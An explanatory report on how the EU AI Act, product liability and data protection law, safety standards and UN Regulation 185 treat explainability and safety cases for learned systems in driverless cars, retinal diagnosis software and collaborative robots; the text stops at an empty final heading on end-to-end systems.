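# What safety rules for driving, medical diagnosis and industrial robots require of explainability in learned systems

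## Assurance, explanation and hybrid designs: the basic ideas

In machine learning, engineers build software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Many of the most capable models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, often millions of them, and a single number rarely means anything to a person. Regulators and standards bodies now have to decide when such software may drive a car, diagnose a patient or control a robot that works beside people. As part of that decision, they must consider whether anyone can explain why the system acted as it did, and how much safety depends on being able to explain it.

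Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on a clear road and the van behind runs into it. An accident investigator will want to know what the software detected as an obstacle. The authority that approved the car will want to know whether every other car of that model will do the same. In a clinic, a camera photographs the back of a patient's eye and its software reports disease of the retina, the light-sensitive layer there. The doctor needs a good enough reason to act on the report or overrule it, and the patient may want a plain explanation before agreeing to treatment. In a factory, a robot arm that should slow down near people keeps its speed as a worker steps up to it. The worker wants to know whether it is safe to go back. The engineer who investigates must first find out whether a sensor broke, or whether every part worked and the detection software failed to recognise somebody who was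 crouching.

### Assurance and the safety case

Safety engineers aim for assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence that others can examine, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) defines assurance similarly. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, because good results on sharp hospital photographs justify little confidence that a system will work on blurred ones from a high-street optician.

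A safety case sets the grounds for that confidence out on paper. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined environment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claim. For the robot arm, a drastically shortened safety case might run:

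- Context: one indoor packing cell with steady lighting and trained staff.
- Claim: the arm slows to a harmless speed before a person can touch it.
- Argument: a harmful contact needs either a missed person or late braking, and both are rare enough.
- Evidence: detection tests on people who stand, bend and crouch; measured braking distances.

A reviewer could accept every test result here and still object to the argument, perhaps by asking about a worker half hidden behind a pallet.

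Safety cases matured in fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers build to a precise specification and can work out in advance how parts will fail. Lee and colleagues argue that AI does not fit this approach, because developers discover what a trained system can do only by testing it after training, often with no agreed right answer to test against, and an outside supplier may change the model after approval. Their main concern is generative AI, and these problems are smaller for narrower products. A retinal model that its maker freezes at approval does not change, and specialists can supply right answers for its test images. But reviewers still have no line-by-line specification of what the model should count as a diseased retina to check it against.

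McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, doubt that learned models will ever be assured as rigorously as standards require for conventional software, and so think explanation may come to play a larger part. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* maps explanation methods onto a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable there but not sufficient on their own.

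### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The engineer's question about the robot arm reflects a division found throughout the safety standards. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly and failing in a safe way. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it more formally in terms of units that respond correctly to their inputs. The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a heat sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor can overheat. If the sensor fails, the motor loses this protection, so engineers study how such parts fail.

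A functional insufficiency is a dangerous shortfall in what a system can do even when nothing has broken, such as missing a pedestrian in fog. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) traces these shortfalls to two sources. Either the specification is inadequate because it doesn't say what the car should do in some situation, or the hardware and software perform too poorly to meet the specification. The standard leaves faults to a separate series, ISO 26262.

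For learned systems, the distinction determines which kind of explanation is useful. A fault log can be enough to explain a failure caused by a broken sensor. In the case of the crouching worker, the log shows that every component was working properly, so the engineer has to find out what the detection model responds to and what its training examples left out.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

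The vocabulary is inconsistent. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges this in its technical specification on the subject, TS 6254, and does not distinguish explainability from interpretability. The two ideas are still worth keeping apart.

The AI vocabulary standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines explainability as the capacity of an AI system to express the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. The industry association ITI (2022) adopts this definition and adds that explaining why a system took an action does not mean arguing that the action was the best one, so even a disastrous decision can be fully explainable. The newer specification, published three years after the standard, ties explainability to "a given human audience", so a maker who relies on it has to name the people who are supposed to understand.

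A model is interpretable if a person can assign meanings to its internal elements and follow them. A short decision tree is interpretable because each branch tests a condition, such as whether the pressure is above a certain value, and a reader can follow the branches to the answer. TS 6254 uses a nearly equivalent term, "intrinsic interpretability", and notes that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify even when anyone may inspect it. Transparency means that the maker communicates the system's data sources, measured performance, known limits and design choices to the people concerned, which is possible even if nobody can interpret the model.

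When a model is unreadable, developers turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output after the model has run. Many such methods rank the input features by their influence on the output. A readable model is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is usually an approximation and can therefore misrepresent the model. Citing earlier research, Ward and Habli (2020) warn in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* that even explanations that closely match the model can mislead. They do not capture causes, several quite different explanations may fit the same model equally well, and a small change in the input can produce a different explanation.

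Some researchers conclude that critical decisions should rest only on interpretable models. McDermid and colleagues disagree because such models often perform worse, and a less capable detector is itself a hazard. They doubt that explanations given during a drive would help people in an automated car, so a stronger network might be better if combined with methods good enough to analyse incidents afterwards. Their position is persuasive for cars but less so when a doctor must immediately accept or reject a diagnosis.

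TS 6254 also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Visible bleeding on a retinal photograph may justify a diagnosis even though the network responded to something else, such as the make of the camera. That patient's diagnosis is still correct, but an investigator who mistook the justification for the rationale would miss a defect that could harm patients at another clinic.

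### Four people who may ask why

McDermid and colleagues group the people who want explanations according to why and when they want them. Four of their groups matter most when software can injure someone. The "operator" below corresponds to their expert user, such as a clinician or a remote pilot.

| Who asks | When | For what purpose | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Before approval | To judge confidence and compliance | The model as a whole and its data |
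| Operator | During use | To accept, query or override a result | The single decision, with some grasp of the model |
| Investigator | After an accident | To find what went wrong and prevent a repeat | The single decision and the model as a whole |
| Person affected | At the decision, or later in a dispute | To challenge the result | The single decision |

In the same article, McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks' accuracy was almost identical, at 86.5% and 87.1%. But a feature-ranking method showed that the slightly more accurate network gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on signs a clinician would consider, such as depth of breathing. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this difference.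 The ranking did not prove the less accurate network fairer, since a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women unequally, but a regulator could use it to decide what to ask next.

That ranking would do little for the other three. At the opposite end is a coloured overlay that marks the suspicious areas on one retinal photograph. The doctor can compare it with the image and form a view, but it means little to the patient until somebody explains it. An assessor learns almost nothing from it about the next ten thousand patients. An investigator a year later needs to know which version of the software ran, on which image, and whether anyone kept a record. These needs can also conflict. Under TS 6254, an explanation for an end user may favour ease of understanding over faithfulness to the system's inner workings, whereas an investigator needs faithfulness more than ease of understanding.

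One solution is to set separate requirements for different groups of people, and engineers have shown that such requirements can be testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft that became IEEE Standard 7001-2021. The draft grades the transparency of autonomous systems on a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. For accident investigators of robots, level 1 requires a recording device. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements, level 3 adds the high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. The levels for users are different, going from a manual at level 1 to a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3. A high grade for one group implies nothing about the grades for the others. Winfield and colleagues concede that some of the higher levels required techniques that were still being researched when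 they wrote.

### How much interpretability is enough

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme turned these differences into guidance for developers. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward treats interpretability as one of several routes to assurance and asks what a project needs to explain, when, and to whom. The answers depend on the hazard. A project may need to explain accidents after they happen for legal reasons. Where no accident is permissible, the priority is a model whose behaviour people can predict.

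Ward and Habli put the same thinking into a reusable piece of safety case. They use "interpretable" broadly, to cover post-hoc explanation as well as readable models. The top claim says that the system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three further claims must hold it up:

- The method is right: it explains the correct thing, and does so faithfully.
- The context is right, which means the time, the setting and the audience. A clinician may need a reason with every diagnosis, a car perhaps only after an incident.
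- The format is one that the audience can follow.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a retinal system from the AI company DeepMind. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map, although they cannot see how either network reaches its output. Ward and Habli consider this sufficient for clinicians. Their evidence is weak because it consists only of the design and the map, and they cite no trial in which the map helped clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis. If the second network draws a wrong conclusion from an accurate map, the clinician gets no reason for that conclusion.

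The same approach yields four questions about any law or standard: what it requires (an explanation, a log, a test result, or nothing on the subject), who must comply, when they must do so, and what evidence is enough. The EU AI Act, for example, divides duties between the supplier of a system and the organisation that uses it. Rules with similar wording can require different evidence. If a rule requires doctors to understand an output, a paragraph in the manual might be enough, or the maker might have to run a trial with doctors.

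### Three ways to join logic to a network

A hybrid logic-neural design, also called neurosymbolic, combines neural networks with explicit rules or logical reasoning. ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes symbolic AI, which applies explicitly defined rules to symbols, from subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly and gives outputs with some probability of error. An assessor can read and dispute a rule such as "stop for pedestrians", but nobody can do that with a network's parameters. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) count certification and meaningful explanation among the field's most promising uses. Engineers can put the logic in three places.

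One hybrid design places a supervisor, which researchers often call a shield, outside the network. The supervisor is usually a set of written rules that checks each action the learned component proposes and can replace it. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception, so a rule about following distance does not protect anyone if the measured distance is wrong.

Logic can also constrain the network's outputs, for instance by forbidding it to label the same traffic light both "red" and "green". Marra and colleagues stress the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Penalties during training make violations less likely but don't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on a new input. A checking layer at the end can reject or repair an output that breaks the rule.

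In another hybrid design, the network recognises concepts, such as a pedestrian or a red light, and logical rules derive the decision from them. A person can then trace which concepts led to which action and correct errors. The trace accurately reflects the rules but, as Marra and colleagues point out, does not explain how the network arrived at its concepts. Training can also produce reasoning shortcuts, in which the system gives correct answers even though a learned concept means something other than its name.

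All three designs still depend on the network to perceive the scene correctly. If it misses the crouching worker, a rule to slow down for people is never triggered, and the trace will correctly show that the software detected nobody. An investigator can use the trace to establish that the failure was in perception and not in the rules. Before approval, though, an assessor needs to know how often such misses will happen, which requires testing the detector on people in many postures.

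## The EU AI Act: one law, three sectors, three results

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and others fall on the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. For retinal software, the provider is the maker and the deployer is normally the clinic.

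A driverless car, a retinal diagnosis system and a robot arm that detects people can all count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Only the diagnosis system will have to meet the Act's requirements directly, and not before 2 August 2028. Car makers follow vehicle law instead. Robot makers were also due to come under the Act, until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to machinery law.

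### A purpose and no method

Articles 11 to 14 contain most of the Act's requirements for explanation. Article 11 obliges the provider to write technical documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products before sale. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the contents. They include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider whose network has millions of parameters would presumably describe the inputs and settings that matter most, since it could hardly account for each parameter. The documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies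 must accept.

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Such a log helps an investigator establish what happened and when, but the article does not require a record of the system's reasons. The requirement therefore falls short of level 4 on Winfield and colleagues' scale for accident investigators.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The qualifier implies that the drafters expected some high-risk systems to have no such ability.

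The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the people who oversee a system while it runs. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. The article's only guidance on how to interpret the output is a mention of "the interpretation tools and methods available", given as an example.

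These provisions state a purpose but do not specify a method. A provider could offer a readable model, a coloured overlay on the image or a confidence score, and might argue that a specialist needs only a good manual with measured error rates. The Act also leaves open what evidence a provider must produce. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures will help deployers interpret the output, but it does not require a trial with deployers. An assessor could still reasonably ask for one, because the test in Article 13 is whether deployers can interpret the output, and describing the screen does not show that they can. The wording on automation bias is weaker. A warning in a training course may make doctors aware of the bias without making them better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

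These articles also give hybrid designs no advantage over plain networks. Written rules make the "general logic" easier to document, but the provider must still account for the network's training. The Act does distinguish learned systems from rule-based ones elsewhere. Its data quality criteria cover training, validation and testing data for systems with a trained model, but only testing data for systems without one. In 2026 the European Union also added a list of technology codes that notified bodies use to declare their competence. The list has separate codes for symbolic AI and for machine learning on images but none for a combination, so the maker of a hybrid retinal system would presumably need a notified body that holds both codes.

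Harmonised standards should supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gains a legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are late, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk duties, citing this delay and slow preparation by national authorities. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. A provider without a harmonised standard to follow must describe in detail how it has met each requirement, which is close to writing a safety case without agreed criteria for judging it. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues hoped in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) that documents such as TS 6254 would clarify what "sufficiently" transparent means. ISO and IEC have since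 published that specification, but an international specification does not in itself create a presumption under EU law.

### Which products the Act reaches

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be of a kind that needs assessment by an outside body.

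The European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its provider intended. Other software used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, does not. In the packing cell, the detector that slows the arm qualifies because it is intended to protect people. A program that chooses the quickest packing order qualifies only if an error in it could make the arm hit somebody.

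The words "failure or malfunctioning" fit a broken part better than a functional insufficiency. A court would probably read them broadly, given the Act's protective aim, but the definition is unclear on this point. The change affects diagnostic software less because the software is usually the regulated device itself.

Even if a system meets both conditions, most of the Act may not apply to it, depending on whether Annex I lists the relevant product law in Section A or Section B. Section A includes the laws on toys and recreational boats and the two EU regulations on medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). The high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products. Only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products, and Articles 11 to 14 are not among them.

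| Sector | Place in Annex I | How the requirements of Articles 11 to 14 take effect | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Section B from the start | The Commission takes them into account when it writes certain rules under vehicle law | None |
| Machinery, including robots | Section A, then Section B from July 2026 | The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
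| Medical devices | Section A | They apply directly, within the assessment of the device | 2 August 2028 |

For cars, the duty to take the requirements into account is weak. The European Union expects the Section B laws to incorporate matching requirements only "in due course". The rules on what a driverless car's maker must explain are in vehicle law and instruments such as UN Regulation 185.

The transfer to machinery law is firmer. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which already has some clauses on learned safety functions. It must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its provisions on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery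 has its own AI standards, a robot maker may rely on those written for the AI Act. But if the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's own requirements do not automatically apply in the meantime.

Medical devices remain under the Act, but the exact duties on device makers could change before they first apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where device law, or another Section A law, already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It may then limit the duplicated duties, including those in Articles 11 to 14, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall.

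The other qualification is that a maker who lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028 may go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A retinal model that its maker froze at approval in 2025 could therefore stay in private clinics indefinitely without an Annex IV file. This creates a perverse incentive, because redesigning an old product to make it easier to interpret may bring it under the full requirements for the first time.

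### Duplicate rules or a gap in protection

Medical devices nearly followed machinery into Section B. The Commission proposed the move in December 2025 as part of a revision of the device regulations that aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). Devices would remain within the Act's scope but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific rules later (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*). Parliament then tried to make the same move through the Omnibus, voting for it by a large majority on 26 March 2026 (Medical Device Network).

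Manufacturers object mainly to duplication. A device maker already runs a risk management system, keeps a technical file and submits to assessment under device law. The AI Act also requires all three, in different words and with standards that are not ready. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* favours putting the AI requirements into the sector's own law, so that a company has a single route to compliance. The European Union made a similar argument when it transferred machinery, citing possible overlaps and the need to simplify.

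But the same regulation's recitals describe the AI Act as adding to product law without duplicating it, because the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. Providers may already include the AI work in their existing risk and quality systems, and the Commission must publish guidance on how to do so by 1 August 2027. Duplicate paperwork is a good reason to merge two files, but a poor reason to drop the questions about interpretation if device law does not include them.

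Health Action International, which campaigned against the move, warns in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. It does not accept that copying the Act's requirements into device law would solve this problem.

This objection is stronger against the medical proposal than against the machinery transfer, because the Commission must add matching requirements for machinery by a fixed date, while the December 2025 proposal would let it decide whether to add any for medical devices. But the provisions that the Commission must reflect for machinery do not include Article 26, which sets the deployer's duties, among them an employer's duty to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. A factory worker beside a robot may therefore lose a right to information, and the manufacturer's manual would not replace it.

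In the end the member states, in the Council, kept devices in Section A. MedTech Europe reports that the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. Parliament accepted the compromise in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

The dispute has since returned to the revision of the device regulations, which Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* had predicted would be its main forum. Parliament's health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*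 (2026).

The revision could also shrink the Act's reach by changing which devices need an outside assessment. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks on devices. Software counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) only if device law requires an outside assessment. If the revision removed that requirement for some diagnostic software, that software would no longer count as high-risk, even if the device regulations stayed in Section A.

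### What patients and injured people can demand

The Act gives people affected by a decision one right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), they may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and its main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

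The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. These fall in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. Most diagnostic devices are high-risk because of the product law in Annex I instead, so their patients do not have this right, even though a wrong diagnosis can harm their health. Annex III does include some medical uses, such as systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The Act therefore lets people demand an explanation when a bank uses AI to refuse them a loan, but usually not when a clinic uses AI to rule out eye disease.

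Data protection law fills part of this gap. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of certain automated decisions about them, and Article 22 lets them contest such decisions. Fresz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the two articles together create a right to explanation, which legal scholars had disputed for years. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely confirmed this reading in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

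Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it normally does not apply to a diagnosis when a doctor weighs the software's report and then decides for herself. Whether it applies is less clear if she approves every report without looking at the image. In its earlier SCHUFA ruling (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it, and a patient could try to extend that reasoning to a clinic. The patient's argument is much easier if the system diagnoses without a doctor.

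After an injury, the legal question is whether the product was defective rather than why the system made a decision. The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both. The injured person must still show that the presumed defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The directive applies to cars, robots and diagnostic devices, whichever section of the AI Act's Annex I lists them.

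The Directive does not oblige a maker to explain its model, but a maker that cannot do so is more likely to be held liable. A robot maker that can show from its logs and tests why the arm kept moving has a chance of rebutting the presumption. Fresz and colleagues add that a maker cannot escape liability just because it could not foresee what its AI would do in a particular dangerous situation. They leave open whether an automated car is defective whenever it causes an accident that a human driver would have avoided. Critics of that test want a standard suited to automated systems, since such cars may prevent many accidents while causing a few that no human would.

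### Different laws need different explanations

An explanation that satisfies one of these laws may be useless under another. Fresz and colleagues examined this with a list of 17 properties, twelve from an earlier review of explanation methods and five of their own about how people produce and use explanations. They then worked out which properties matter in three areas of law. The most telling differences are these:

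| | Company directors' duties | Right to explanation | Product safety and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check whether a recommendation is plausible | Understand and contest a decision | Find defects and rule them out as far as possible |
| Audience | Laypeople and experts in the subject | Laypeople | Machine-learning experts |
| Faithful to the model | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Covers all the important factors | Needed, within what the reader can absorb | Needed, within what the reader can absorb | Not needed |
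| Same input always gives the same explanation | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Stored for later examination | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Procedure for objecting | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Recommended form | Ranking of input features | Such a ranking, plus the changes that would alter the result | Readable model, or an explanation of the whole model |

An engineer looking for defects can run an explanation method that gives inconsistent results many times and keep whatever it finds, but a patient given two different explanations of the same diagnosis would have no way to choose between them. An engineer can also use a method that shows only whether a network relies on gender, which would tell a patient little about her own result.

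The column on company directors is relevant to medicine because doctors face a similar legal problem. In its 2011 ISION ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed directors to rely on an outside expert if the expert is independent and qualified, and if the directors supply all the relevant facts and check the advice for plausibility. Some scholars think directors can check an AI's advice by comparing it with their own experience. Fresz and colleagues disagree. They argue that a plausibility check means examining the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, which nobody can do with only a result. On this view, a doctor who must interpret a diagnosis and perhaps override it under Article 14 would also need more than a percentage on a screen.

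People who contest a decision could be given a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have produced a different result, such as "with five years in your job, you would have got the loan". Fresz and colleagues consider this insufficient on its own because it reveals so little about how the system reached its decision. In C-203/22, however, the Court of Justice indicated that an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. That may work for credit, where an applicant can act on the answer, but it is of little use to a patient who cannot change the retina on which a diagnosis was based.

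All three areas need explanations that are faithful to the model, and Fresz and colleagues find that current methods cannot guarantee this. They suggest running several methods and comparing the results instead, but agreement between methods does not prove that an explanation is faithful, and there is no accepted procedure for when they conflict. They also want a confidence estimate with each prediction, and a second one for the explanation when it is meant for directors or people affected by a decision. For product safety, they accept that enough testing and documentation might make explanation methods unnecessary.

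An explanation method can expose a defect in a model, but an engineer would need a correct account of the whole model to show that it has no defects. Fresz and colleagues know of no practical way to produce such an account for a large network. They think readable models come closest, provided that the models use features people understand. A hybrid system that applies written rules to learned concepts meets that condition only if its training has not produced reasoning shortcuts.

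## UN Regulation 185: approval of driverless cars by safety case

The AI Act leaves driverless cars to vehicle law, much of which begins in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and decision-making while active. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority examines a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and the authority mostly intervenes afterwards.

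Both texts require a safety case from the manufacturer, supported by an audit of the company, several kinds of testing, and monitoring on the road. The manufacturer's main duties do not include explaining why a car made a particular decision. Governments have begun to discuss whether this is adequate for a car driven by a single neural network.

### One set of requirements under two agreements

Regulation 185 is part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global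 rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given the wait as roughly one month.

GTR 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement. Twelve members voted for the regulation, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each member is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law, and must give WP.29 its reasons in writing if it finds it cannot.

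In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to an authority that merely accepts a car approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Under mutual recognition, one authority may therefore be the only one required to be competent to judge a maker's safety case, while dozens of countries rely on its judgement.

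### What the maker has to produce

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the two drafts rely more on the maker's management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. The general standard requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". One clause of the January 2026 draft went further, requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions".

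A useful test of these duties is a case in which a car brakes hard on a clear road, causing the van behind to hit it. A manufacturer's evidence falls under four headings.

A safety management system covers how a company assigns responsibility for safety, finds and reduces risks, controls its suppliers and learns from incidents. An authority audits the system. The auditor might establish that engineers review every case of sudden braking in test drives, but still not learn why the network brakes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft did not make clear what qualifications an auditor needs, how often audits must take place or whether one country would accept another's audits.

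Testing has to combine simulation, test tracks and public roads. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the firm Shoosmiths, notes that none of these methods is sufficient alone. A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but a network may react to small differences between simulated and real images. A track has real light and real sensors but room for only a few scenarios. Road driving is the most realistic, but a car may drive for months before it meets one unexpected shadow of the kind that makes it brake. Makers must therefore show that their simulations are credible. The draft also asked for the qualifications of the staff who work with the simulation tools, which the Alliance considered far too prescriptive for a rule that was supposed to be about performance. That objection is fair for individual employees, but it does not extend to the credibility of the simulator, which will supply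 most of the evidence on rare events.

In the draft, the safety case brings this material together in a description of the system, a safety concept and an argument built from claims and evidence, much like the one for the packing cell. For sudden braking, a maker might claim that the car brakes without cause less often than a careful human driver would, and support the claim with results from all three kinds of test. An independent reviewer must review the case. The draft did not specify whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company, and the Alliance wanted to allow in-house reviewers who are organisationally separate from the team whose work they check. An approval authority then assesses the case and may run its own tests.

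Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports the safety case but warns that without independent assessment it could become "a documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides what is safe enough. The quality of that assessment is still uncertain. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement.

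Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about most of the draft, but both object that it does not say how to measure whether a car matches a careful human driver. A British proposal of May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each maker explain how it determines and applies this benchmark. One maker could compare its car with a model of an attentive driver, and another could work from a description of how good drivers behave. The assessor could then see each maker's reasoning, but two authorities could still accept quite different levels of safety.

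The last heading, monitoring after release, requires makers to notify authorities promptly of the most serious events, report other significant ones soon afterwards, and send periodic reports on wider trends. The draft counted an injury as significant if it needed medical attention, which the Alliance thought could cover an injury for which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports was more concerned about missing information and wanted reports to give the distance driven with the system active, because a count of crashes means little without it.

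### Where an explanation comes in

Neither NHTSA's outline of the draft nor Gardner's summary of the adopted text lists a duty to explain individual driving decisions. Before approval, the maker must explain its argument that the whole system is safe, and the assessor must be able to understand it.

The regulation is technology-neutral, so its requirements are the same whether engineers wrote the driving rules by hand or a network learned to drive from examples. A statement on the use of artificial intelligence nevertheless accompanied the draft GTR. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a clarification of that statement, dated 19 December 2025, from OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers. Governments were still debating how authorities should treat learned driving systems ten months later.

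The maker's analysis of the cause is the closest thing to an explanation that accident investigators get. The Alliance lists "root cause determinations" among the information that the draft's reporting rules would require, and the car must carry a data recorder. After the collision with the van, a maker might report that the software braked for an obstacle that did not exist. An authority could accept this as the cause, but the reporting duty produces a real explanation only if authorities ask what made the network detect an obstacle there and whether the next software version would do the same.

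People inside the car may eventually get a modest explanation too. Some automated systems need a fallback user, who must be ready to take over the driving. If the user asks for control but is not paying enough attention, the system may have to cancel the handover. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the system should then promptly tell the user that it has cancelled the handover and why. A cancelled handover is much easier to explain than phantom braking, because the handover can depend on a written condition, such as where the user is looking.

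### The dispute over end-to-end systems

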